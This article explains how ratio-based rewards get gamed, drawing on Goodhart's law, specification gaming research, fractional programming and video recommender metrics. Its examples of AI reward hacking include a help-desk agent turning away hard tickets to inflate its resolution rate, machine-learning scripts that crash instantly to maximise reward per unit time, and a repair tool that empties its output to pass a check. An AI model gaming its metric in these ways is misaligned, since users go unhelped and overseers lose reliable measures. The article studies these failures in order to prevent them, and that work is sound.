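# How rewards built on measured ratios of behaviour are gamed, and what matched control conditions can do about it

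## What a ratio reward is, and how a measure fails as a target

A ratio reward is a reward or score equal to one measured quantity divided by another. Websites divide clicks by the number of times they show a link, and programmers divide the running time of an old program by that of a new one. Ratios are convenient because they put large and small cases on one scale, but a ratio can rise when what its designer cares about has not improved. Researchers in economics, machine learning and finance have each met this problem, but they have no common name for it.

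A six-legged walking robot illustrates the gap between a measured ratio and the behaviour people associate with it. The press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that recovers from a broken leg in about two minutes by drawing on gaits worked out beforehand in simulation. These gaits came from an evolutionary search, which varies candidate controllers and keeps the good ones. The search kept the best gait for every cell of a six-dimensional grid, in which each dimension was the fraction of time that one leg's foot touched the ground, from 100% down to 0%. After 20 million evaluations, which took roughly two weeks on one machine, the grid held about 13,000 gaits.

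One cell required each of the six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time, and the team expected it to stay empty. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who evolve programs and robots, reports that video showed the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each run, so the robot's starting position did not count.

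The search in this experiment maximised speed within each cell, and foot contact divided by total time was a condition that the cell imposed. Lehman and colleagues therefore class the result as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, separate from their cases of badly specified goals. But the measurement covered only the feet, so a robot could reach 0% by flipping over and walking on its elbows, a gait nobody had pictured. If a designer had rewarded low foot contact in the hope of light, quick steps, the upside-down robot would have received the maximum reward.

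In another story from the same collection, the score was itself a ratio. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one on its average ground speed, distance divided by time, over a life of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. The fix was to let each creature settle before measuring its motion. Every creature had the same ten seconds, so dividing by time didn't affect which one won. The problem was the numerator, which counted falling as travel. In many ratio rewards, the system can influence the denominator as well.

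In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that the training process assigns to what the agent does. A fitness function plays the same role in evolutionary search. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions. The intended behaviour is what the designer wants the system to do, and a proxy is a measurable stand-in for that behaviour.

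Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, illustrate the difference between a goal and its proxy with a home-cleaning robot. The designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. That is hard to measure, so the designer might reward the robot for reducing visible clutter instead. The robot can do well on that proxy by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. If the proxy were a ratio, the clear floor as a share of all the floor in view, the robot could also raise its score by pointing its camera at a bare corner.

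### Kinds of ratio reward

There is no standard classification of these scores, but the five kinds below cover the common ones. For each kind, the right-hand column gives one way to improve the score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

| Kind | Everyday example | An easier way to a better figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a whole | The share of a book that a reader finishes | Pick thinner books |
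| Rate per opportunity | Sales per customer who enters a shop | Turn browsers away at the door |
| Output per unit of cost | Kilometres per litre of fuel | Make only the trips that run downhill |
| Performance relative to a baseline | Last year's race time divided by this year's | Run slowly last year |
| Behaviour in one condition relative to another | Hours of sleep on nights without coffee, divided by hours on nights with it | Stay up late on the coffee nights |

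Picking thinner books, turning browsers away and driving only downhill are all forms of selection, which raises a ratio by changing which cases count. The slow race changes the baseline, the reference performance that a result is compared with. The coffee example needs two measurements of the same sleeper, one in the condition of interest and one in a matched control condition, which is the same in every other respect. A score that compares the two, by ratio or by difference, is a contrast score. The kinds overlap, since a success rate is both a share of attempts and a rate per opportunity, and a contrast score's control condition is a sort of baseline.

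### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind such shortcuts is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England. His entry *Goodhart's law*, which a blog reposted in 2018, describes how it arose. In the early 1970s central banks began to adopt monetary targets, aiming to control inflation by managing some measure of the stock of money. Each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen. Some of the failed relationships concerned the velocity of money, which is a ratio (national income divided by the money stock), but the banks targeted the stock.

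In a paper given at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart said that a regularity found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists the paper as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart meant the line as a joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and did not expect people to use it seriously.

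The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is later and broader than Goodhart's own. It comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, according to McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge web page on the law's history. The setting also differs from Goodhart's, since *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities. Goodhart's wording is more useful for ratio rewards. It describes a relationship between two quantities that weakens when someone puts pressure on it, so it directs attention to what the ratio used to correlate with, and why. Strathern's version is about the measure itself and doesn't allow for partial failure.

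Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with finding the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell was interested in how people exploit the indicators by which others judge them. Goodhart's account includes such reactions and adds that authorities want to show they met the targets they set, so they may tolerate manipulation they have noticed.

### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

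Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure covered by "Goodhart's law". In their set-up, a regulator (any person or body in charge) cares about a goal $G$ but can see only a metric $M$, and keeps the cases in which $M$ exceeds some threshold. Their paper does not single out ratios, so the ratio examples here are additions.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If $M$ equals $G$ plus random error, the cases with the highest $M$ tend to have both high $G$ and errors in their favour, so their $G$ is on average lower than their $M$. Suppose 200 shop assistants each sell to half of their customers in the long run, and each has served three customers so far. About 25 of them will have sold to all three by luck, and a manager who promotes them for a perfect rate will not be choosing better sellers. Manheim and Garrabrant regard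 this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric, though in their simple model selection still does some good. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected luck, here by pulling every extreme rate back towards the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that how much harm remains depends on how common very large errors are.

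A proxy can also fail because selection pushes it outside the range in which anyone checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal failure. The regulator may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extreme. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can tolerate. A ratio such as calls handled per hour at a call centre can fail in the same way. Between six and ten calls an hour, a higher figure may well reflect skill, but an employee who handles sixty is hanging up on people. The robot's 0% cell resembles this, since a rule of thumb about foot contact that held for upright gaits would not have applied to a robot on its back. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change in behaviour is sharp.

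Causal failure happens when the regulator's intervention disturbs the link between metric and goal, and it can happen without extreme values. In Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest case, a teacher changes the grades, which raises the metric without improving learning. A teacher might instead drill general test-taking skills, after which scores on two tests become less correlated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) describes a version from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but selecting for length produces longer answers without the added information. A hospital can make the same mistake with a share. Suppose its manager sees that patients who receive good care tend to go home within three days, and orders the wards to discharge everyone on day three. The share of short stays rises to 100% and no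 longer indicates how good the care is.

In the adversarial case, the measure fails because of another party with its own goals. That party may already want something else and exploit the regulator's metric to get it, or the regulator may create the motive by rewarding the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal in the second situation as its old goal plus the metric $M$. They name this situation after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that involves a ratio, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. An acceptance rate is offers divided by applications, so each rejection lowers it, however qualified the applicant.

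These mechanisms often occur together, and in a trained AI system they are hard to tell apart. Training resembles selection by the regulator, since it keeps whatever scores well. It also resembles payment for the metric, at least once a system is capable enough to work out how it is scored. Gao and colleagues judged in 2022 that the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. In 2026 Dharna and colleagues concluded from first-hand accounts across machine learning that large modern models have the old failures and can make them worse.

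### Specification gaming and hackable rewards

In AI research, the usual name for the resulting behaviour is specification gaming. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, defines it as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When a trained system does this to gain reward, researchers also call it reward hacking. In one of DeepMind's examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. An example from Lehman and colleagues is closer to what happens with ratios. Researchers tested an automatic repair tool on a faulty sorting program by checking whether the numbers in the output were in order. The tool made the program return an empty list, which passed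 the check because it contained nothing out of order.

Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on the intention behind the task. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, an unorthodox move the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say they have no objective way to draw a line between the two ends. Elbow walking belongs near Move 37, because the task for that cell of the grid was to find a fast gait that didn't use the feet.

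Skalse and colleagues replace the question of intention with a comparison of two reward functions, the true one and the proxy. Write $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the true reward function, with later rewards possibly counting for less, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for its total under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the two functions rank in opposite order:

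$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite order, the pair is unhackable, and an improvement on the proxy can never make things worse. The paper's example is a robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. The proxy rewards only a clean attic. A policy that cleans the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while a policy that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even though it still omits the kitchen.

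The same definition applies to ratios. Suppose the true reward is the number of problems a system solves out of 100, and the proxy is problems solved divided by problems attempted. One policy attempts all 100 and solves 90. Another attempts only the ten easiest and solves all ten. The second policy scores higher on the proxy (1.0 against 0.9) but lower on the true reward (10 against 90).

Unhackable pairs are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may use any policy, including ones that act at random, a pair is unhackable only when the two functions rank all policies identically or when one of them is indifferent between all policies. The reason is easiest to see when policies can be mixed by tossing a weighted coin at the start to decide which one to follow throughout. Suppose the two functions never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither is indifferent between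 all policies. Then they share a best policy and a worst policy, which can be mixed by playing the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same proxy value as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$, for some $\alpha$, and the same true value as the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$, for some $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, the mixture with $\lambda$ halfway between them would beat $\pi$ on one function and lose to it on the other, so the pair would be hackable. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rankings are the same.

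Their proof covers rewards that add up over the steps of a run, and a ratio of totals is not such a reward. But the coin argument requires only that each score rise steadily as $\lambda$ grows, and a ratio of expected totals with a positive denominator does too. The conclusion should therefore hold for ratio rewards of that form, though this is an inference that their paper does not prove.

A hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of policies even when training would never find the harmful one. With a finite list of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. Hacking can also appear late in training. In some published training runs, the true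 reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

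## Why a ratio can rise while the behaviour gets worse

A software agent at a help desk might accept all 100 customer tickets it receives and resolve 60 of them. Its manager rewards it for its resolution rate, which is tickets resolved divided by tickets accepted. If the agent learns to resolve ten more of the same 100 tickets, the rate rises from 60% to 70%. If it instead turns away the 40 hardest tickets and resolves 55 of the remaining 60, the rate rises to 92%, although five fewer customers get help. This can happen without the agent getting any better at the work. If 55 of its original successes were easy tickets and five were hard ones, refusing the hard tickets removes five successes and 35 failures from the calculation.

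Write $N$ for the numerator, $D$ for the denominator and $R$ for their ratio. Since $\ln R = \ln N - \ln D$, a small change in the ratio splits into two parts:

$$d(\ln R) = \frac{dN}{N} - \frac{dD}{D}$$

The percentage change in the ratio is roughly the percentage change in the numerator minus the percentage change in the denominator. For large changes, the logarithms give the exact split. When the agent turns away 40 tickets, the numerator contributes $\ln(55/60)$, about −0.09, and the denominator contributes $-\ln(60/100)$, about +0.51. The whole improvement comes from the smaller denominator, and the fall in the numerator slightly reduces it.

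The formula also shows how much a refusal raises the rate compared with a resolution. If an agent has resolved 60 of 100 tickets, resolving one more of them raises the rate by a sixtieth of its value, or 1.7%. Refusing one that it would have failed raises the rate by about a hundredth, or 1%. One refusal is therefore worth 0.6 of a resolution, and in general it is worth $R$ of a resolution. At a rate of 60%, an optimiser, meaning any process that searches for a higher score, gains more for the same effort by refusing hopeless tickets if a refusal takes less than 60% of the effort of an extra resolution. A refusal may take far less, because it needs only one sentence and resolving harder tickets may take new skills.

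The same applies to tickets the agent has some chance of resolving. If it has probability $p$ of resolving a ticket, refusing that ticket removes $p$ expected successes from the numerator and one ticket from the denominator. The expected ratio rises whenever $p$ is less than the current ratio $R$, so the agent gains by refusing any ticket that is harder than the current average. Each refusal raises that average, so the agent may then gain by refusing tickets that were previously worth accepting.

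### The hidden price on the denominator

Fractional programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with ratios, shows where this process ends. In the 1960s Charnes and Cooper found a way to turn the maximisation of a ratio of linear functions into an ordinary linear problem. Werner Dinkelbach's *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967) extended the subject to nonlinear ratios with an algorithm based on a theorem by Jagannathan. Let $\rho^*$ be the best ratio that any policy can achieve. The policy that achieves it also maximises

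$$N - \rho^* D.$$

The theorem holds because $N/D \le \rho^*$ for every policy. If $D$ is positive, multiplying by it gives $N - \rho^* D \le 0$, and only a policy with the best ratio reaches zero. The converse also holds. Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976) state in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* that a number $\rho$ is the maximum ratio if and only if the largest value of $N - \rho D$ is zero.

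A ratio reward therefore implicitly penalises the denominator. An agent rewarded for its resolution rate behaves as if each ticket it accepted subtracted $\rho^*$ from its count of resolved tickets. Dinkelbach's algorithm finds $\rho^*$ iteratively. It takes the ratio of some starting policy as a trial value of $\rho$, finds the policy that maximises $N - \rho D$, and uses the new policy's ratio as the next value of $\rho$.

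Suppose the help-desk agent has a 12.5% chance of resolving each of the 40 hardest tickets, an 80% chance for each of 20 middling ones, and an average chance of 97.5% across the 40 easy ones. One of the easy tickets is a password reset, which the agent has a 99% chance of resolving. Its chance for each of the other 39 is just under 97.5%.

| Price per accepted ticket | Tickets worth accepting | Expected number resolved | Resulting ratio |
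|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 55 | 91.7% |
| 0.917 | 40 | 39 | 97.5% |
| 0.975 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |

The threshold for accepting a ticket rises with performance, so each new policy accepts fewer tickets. The last policy accepts one password reset and refuses 99 customers. The same thing would happen with other numbers, because the average of any group is at most the value of its best member. With no minimum denominator, the best average comes from accepting only the ticket most likely to succeed.

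Sometimes the designer wants the penalty that a ratio puts on its denominator. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) compares two ways of playing a game that pays \$1 for a win and costs \$1 for a loss. One strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, which earns \$0.01 per move. The other wins only 60% of the time but takes ten moves on average, which earns \$0.02 per move. The second strategy is better for someone who will play all day, because a long game takes time from other games, so it makes sense to penalise moves. A help desk, however, exists to accept tickets, so a reward that penalises accepting them has the wrong sign on that term.

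Even when the denominator measures a resource worth saving, a policy may be able to shrink it in an unintended way. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small language model to write machine-learning scripts that earn as much reward as possible per unit of running time. From each script's reward, they subtracted its running time multiplied by an estimate of the best achievable reward rate. A script that crashes earns no reward and still has its running time subtracted, so its net score is highest if it crashes at once. Tian and Yang point out that a script which fails on its first line "dominates all honest attempts". The theorem shows why this is nearly true even when the estimated rate is correct: the best honest script nets zero, an instant crash nets almost zero, and all other honest scripts net less than zero.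 They fixed this by treating every failure as if it had used the full time limit and adding a penalty of 10. The method then beat ordinary training on performance alone by an average of 19.2% across a set of machine-learning tasks, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest gains.

Mathematical work on ratios usually assumes some floor on the denominator, but to keep the division well defined rather than to prevent gaming. *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* (2025) lists three conditions for Dinkelbach's method: the set of options is closed, bounded and connected; both parts of the ratio vary continuously; and the denominator is always above zero. *Dynamic Optimization and Learning for Renewal Systems* (2010) assumes a positive minimum for the expected denominator. A help desk that must accept at least one ticket satisfies the positivity condition,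 but its best policy under the ratio is still to accept only one.

Adding a constant to the denominator also avoids dividing by zero. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) adds 1 in a theory of systems that run forever. There, the 1 makes no difference if the denominator grows without limit. In a batch of 100 tickets, however, it lowers the score for accepting only the password reset to 0.99/2, or about 50%. The best choice is then to accept the 40 easy tickets, which scores 39/41, or 95%. A larger constant protects more customers, but it must exceed 380 before the hardest tickets are worth accepting. By then the denominator hardly varies, and the score is close to a plain count of tickets resolved.

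A designer can also add a requirement outside the ratio. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that maximise reward per unit of cost, and warns that such a system may reach its maximum "by doing useless things". It requires the robot to keep returning to certain places for as long as it runs. The method first finds the most efficient policy, then mixes in a small amount of a second policy that visits everywhere, keeping the loss of efficiency within a chosen tolerance. However, the rule sets no minimum frequency, so the smaller the tolerance, the rarer the visits may be. Similarly, a help desk agent required never to stop taking hard tickets could comply by accepting one in every thousand.

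### Averages of ratios

When many ratios are combined, the choice of average can affect the result more than the behaviour does. Suppose the manager also calculates a speedup for each ticket, which is the time a human colleague took divided by the time the agent took. The agent is exactly as fast as the human on nine tickets and 100 times as fast on a password reset. The arithmetic mean of the ten speedups is 10.9×. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten figures and takes the tenth root, is about 1.6×. If the human needed ten minutes for every ticket, the agent cuts the total from 100 minutes to 90.1, so it is only 1.11 times as fast overall.

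An optimiser will work on whatever raises the chosen average most. Doubling the speed of the password reset adds 10 to the arithmetic mean, while doubling the speed on any other ticket adds only 0.1. Every doubling raises the geometric mean by the same factor, so the optimiser no longer has a reason to focus only on the extreme case. But the geometric mean can still reward useless work. Raising the password reset from 100× to 10,000× takes the geometric mean from 1.6× to 2.5× but saves less than six seconds, so total time barely changes.

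The arithmetic mean also gives inconsistent results when the ratio is inverted. If the agent is ten times as fast as the human on one ticket and a tenth as fast on another, its mean speedup over the human is 5.05×, but the human's mean speedup over the agent is also 5.05×. The geometric mean is 1× in both directions.

Averaging a ratio over periods creates another loophole. Suppose the agent resolves 60 of 100 tickets in a five-day week, and the manager averages its five daily rates. If it resolves 12 of 20 each day, the average is 60%. If it accepts and resolves one easy ticket on each of the first four days, and resolves 56 of 96 on Friday, the average is about 92%, even though the week's totals are the same. Dividing total successes by total tickets removes this loophole, but not the incentive to refuse tickets. The fractional programming theorem applies most directly to that pooled ratio.

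### Small and noisy denominators

Ranked by success rate, an agent that has resolved its only ticket places above an agent that has resolved 90 out of 100. The standard error of a success rate, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the long-run success rate and $n$ is the number of independent tickets. If $p$ is 60%, the standard error is about 49 percentage points for one ticket and five points for 100. In a ranking of equally good agents, those with only one ticket will therefore tend to fill both the top and the bottom.

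The remedy for regressional failure is to pull small samples towards the average. One simple version gives each agent a starting record of ten imaginary tickets, six of them resolved. The agent with one success out of one then scores 7/11, or 64%, and the agent with 90 out of 100 scores 96/110, or 87%. This corrects for luck, but an agent that controls its own denominator can also choose to stop after a lucky result. If it may close its queue at any time, it has a 60% chance of resolving the first ticket and can then stop with a perfect record.

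Noise in the denominator causes more trouble, because division magnifies errors near zero. Suppose the human took ten minutes on each ticket, and a faulty clock records the agent's time as anything between zero and ten minutes with equal probability. The recorded speedup exceeds $x$ whenever the recorded time is below $10/x$ minutes, so for $x$ of at least 1

$$P(\text{speedup} > x) = \frac{1}{x}.$$

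One ticket in a hundred will show a speedup above 100×, and one in a thousand will show more than 1,000×. The median is 2×, but the theoretical mean is infinite, so the average over a sample tends to grow as the manager collects more tickets. If the clock never records less than one second, the speedup cannot exceed 600× and the mean falls to about 7.4×, which is still well above the median. The same problem affects any ratio whose denominator has a real chance of falling arbitrarily close to zero while its numerator does not. It can also affect the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's return by a measure of its variability.

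### What theorems about heavy tails cover

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The faulty clock's $1/x$ is a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Several theorems connect heavy tails to Goodhart's law. They start from the model of regressional failure, $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the error, and describe what happens to the goal $G$ in the cases with the highest $M$.

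El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between measure and goal falls to around zero among the top scorers, and strong if it becomes negative. When goal and error both follow normal distributions, the correlation fades extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, stricter selection eventually stops improving the goal but does no harm. If the error instead follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the expected goal, then lowers it back to where it would be with no selection. If goal and error both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is thicker.

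The correlation can become negative because a power-law error tends to overshoot. A case that does worse on the goal needs a larger error to pass the same threshold, and the larger the required error, the larger the expected overshoot. The very highest scores therefore tend to belong to worse cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such errors, a measure whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 may be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14%.

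*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines the terms by the expected goal. The law is weak if the expected goal stays below its maximum, strong if it falls to its minimum, and benign if it still reaches its maximum even though the correlation fades to zero. A bounded goal with an independent power-law error is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 one, because the expected goal returns to its average without falling to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the result is benign whatever the correlation between them. They also construct a strong case, in which the goal is exponential and a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest.

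Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the idea to language models trained on human feedback. Such training raises a learned reward while penalising drift from the starting policy, usually measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the starting policy have a heavy tail and a finite mean, another policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little drift, by making extreme outcomes slightly more common. At the help desk, one ticket in a thousand with a recorded speedup of 10,000× adds ten to the average, even if the agent behaves normally on all the others. If the true utility has a light tail, it may end up no higher than at the start. But if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets utility grow without limit.

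None of these theorems is about ratios, so applying them here takes some inference. A resolution rate lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. But a bounded rate can still be far from the goal, as the help desk shows. Let the goal be the share of all 100 customers who get help, and let the error be the measure minus the goal. Accepting every ticket gives a measure of 0.60 and a goal of 0.60, so the error is zero. Accepting 60 tickets gives a measure of 0.92, a goal of 0.55 and an error of 0.37. Accepting one ticket gives a measure of 0.99, a goal of about 0.01 and an error of 0.98.

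This happens without any extreme values. Dividing makes the error largest where the goal is lowest, which breaks the assumption that the two are independent. Kwa and colleagues show a similar problem in a light-tailed example, where the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only where utility is middling. The highest scores then come from those middling cases, so selecting them gains nothing.

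An unbounded ratio such as the speedup can have a heavy tail, but not every theorem about heavy tails applies to it. The faulty clock's $1/x$ tail has an infinite mean, so Kwa and colleagues' result on drift doesn't apply, because it needs a finite mean. Nor do El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on power laws, which need a finite variance. Kwa and colleagues' second theorem, about keeping only cases above a threshold, allows an error with an infinite mean. If such an error were independent of the goal and the goal had a sufficiently lighter tail, stricter selection would eventually bring the goal back to its average. With the one-second floor, the speedup is bounded and so strictly has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues would still treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

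If a speedup exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, its logarithm exceeds $y$ with probability $e^{-y}$, so taking logarithms turns a heavy tail into a light, exponential one. The geometric mean averages these logarithms. If the goal is bounded and the error is independent of it on the log scale, the result should resemble El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential case, in which stricter selection stops helping but does no harm. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean for noisy ratios, but only when the extreme values are errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that a stock-trading agent whose rewards are squeezed into a bounded range would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses that are real.

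Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. Those scores are learned from human preferences, so we can infer little from the finding about a reward that divides by a measured time.

### Stopping before the decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains over-optimisation without relying on the tails of a distribution. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions possibly counting for less. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the policy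 reaches a face of the solid, training has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

In experiments on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before this fall, which requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops once its path has turned more than $90° - \theta$ away from the proxy's direction, because going further would lower at least one reward that the bound allows to be the true one. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. If the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

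Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the point of decline in advance for general-purpose AI systems. This doesn't contradict Karwowski and colleagues, who can locate a safe stopping point only because they assume a bound on the angle. They suggest estimating that bound by checking some behaviour with a slower but more reliable method, such as expert judgement.

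The theorem's geometry requires a reward that is linear in the frequencies. A ratio $N/D$ is not linear, but $N - \rho D$ is for any fixed $\rho$, so the account should apply to a ratio reward at each value of $\rho$. As performance improves, $\rho$ rises and the proxy's direction turns. On a chart of accepted tickets ($N$) against resolved tickets ($D$), the direction of $N - \rho D$ is 31 degrees away from that of $N$ when the acceptance rate is 60%, and almost 45 degrees away when it is 99%. The angles in the theorem belong to a much larger space, but the chart suggests that a bound that is adequate early in training may be too small later.

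Early stopping also depends on an early period of improvement. At the help desk, the number of customers helped falls from 60 to 55 in the first round of refusals and never recovers. If refusing tickets is the easiest way to raise the ratio from the start, it is better not to train at all.

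## Clicks per showing and the share of a video watched

Video platforms have far more videos than they can show any one viewer, so they use recommender systems to choose among them. Designers want these systems to recommend videos people will enjoy, but enjoyment is hard to observe, so they infer it from clicks and viewing times. Since 2012 the industry has tried a series of such proxies.

### From clicks to watch time

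A video's click-through rate is the number of clicks on its thumbnail, the small picture that advertises it, divided by the number of times the platform showed it. People click before they have seen any of the video, so a misleading thumbnail can raise the rate as much as good content can. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) explained that the site had been choosing recommendations by number of clicks, and compared this with suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. In another post, YouTube admitted that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged. Both posts describe a count of clicks, but dividing by showings doesn't solve the problem, because a deceptive thumbnail also gets more clicks per showing. The blog post *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) quotes YouTube's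 engineers as writing that ranking by click-through rate tends to favour deceptive videos, which viewers abandon partway through.

YouTube switched to watch time, the time people spend viewing. The new system favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time on whatever they watched next. YouTube reported "less clicking, more watching" and an immediate rise in viewing time, which it took as a sign that people were happier with what they found. The rise is weak evidence of that, because a system that optimises viewing time should raise it whether or not people are happier. *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that some people at YouTube, as well as outside critics, thought the emphasis on viewing time favoured outlandish and offensive videos.

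Some video makers tried to exploit these measures by shortening their videos to raise the share that people watched, while others lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube had heard from both groups and told them that these tactics might not work, because the important factor was how much a video contributed to a longer viewing session.

These makers, like those who used misleading thumbnails, caused what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial failure, in which someone with their own goal exploits the measure. A ranking model can also favour the wrong videos when nobody is trying to exploit it. If people spend longer on long videos whatever their quality, a model that ranks by predicted watch time will recommend long videos. Catching deceptive thumbnails would not correct this bias, nor would correcting it stop the model from promoting videos with deceptive thumbnails.

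### Why watch time favours long videos

Short-video apps such as TikTok and its Chinese rival Kuaishou play one video at a time until the viewer swipes to the next. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023) point out that viewers of these apps no longer click to choose a video, so watch time becomes the most important signal of what they like.

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, found in more than 20 billion viewings on Kuaishou that watch time rose with a video's duration. Over 11 months, the app's impressions (single showings of a video to a viewer) also shifted towards long videos. Zhan and colleagues attribute this shift to the platform's goal of increasing watch time. However, their chart omits the absolute numbers, and makers may have uploaded more long videos during those months, so these data alone do not prove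 that the ranking caused the shift.

A ranking model trains on viewings of videos that an earlier model chose. If the earlier model favoured long videos, the new one has more data about them. One standard training method also gave longer viewings more weight, which further increased the influence of long videos.

Zheng, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *DVR*, tested the problem more directly with data from WeChat Channels, the Chinese messaging app's video service. They trained seven recommendation models to predict watch time and compared them with two trivial recommenders, one that ranked videos by length alone and one that ranked them randomly. They also counted "bad cases", recommended videos that the viewer watched for less than two seconds.

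| Recommender | Total watch time of top videos | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 117.4 | 3,850 |
| Length alone | 202.9 | 3,679 |
| NFM (trained model with the most watch time) | 206.1 | 3,550 |
| AFM (trained model with the least watch time) | 158.5 | 3,515 |

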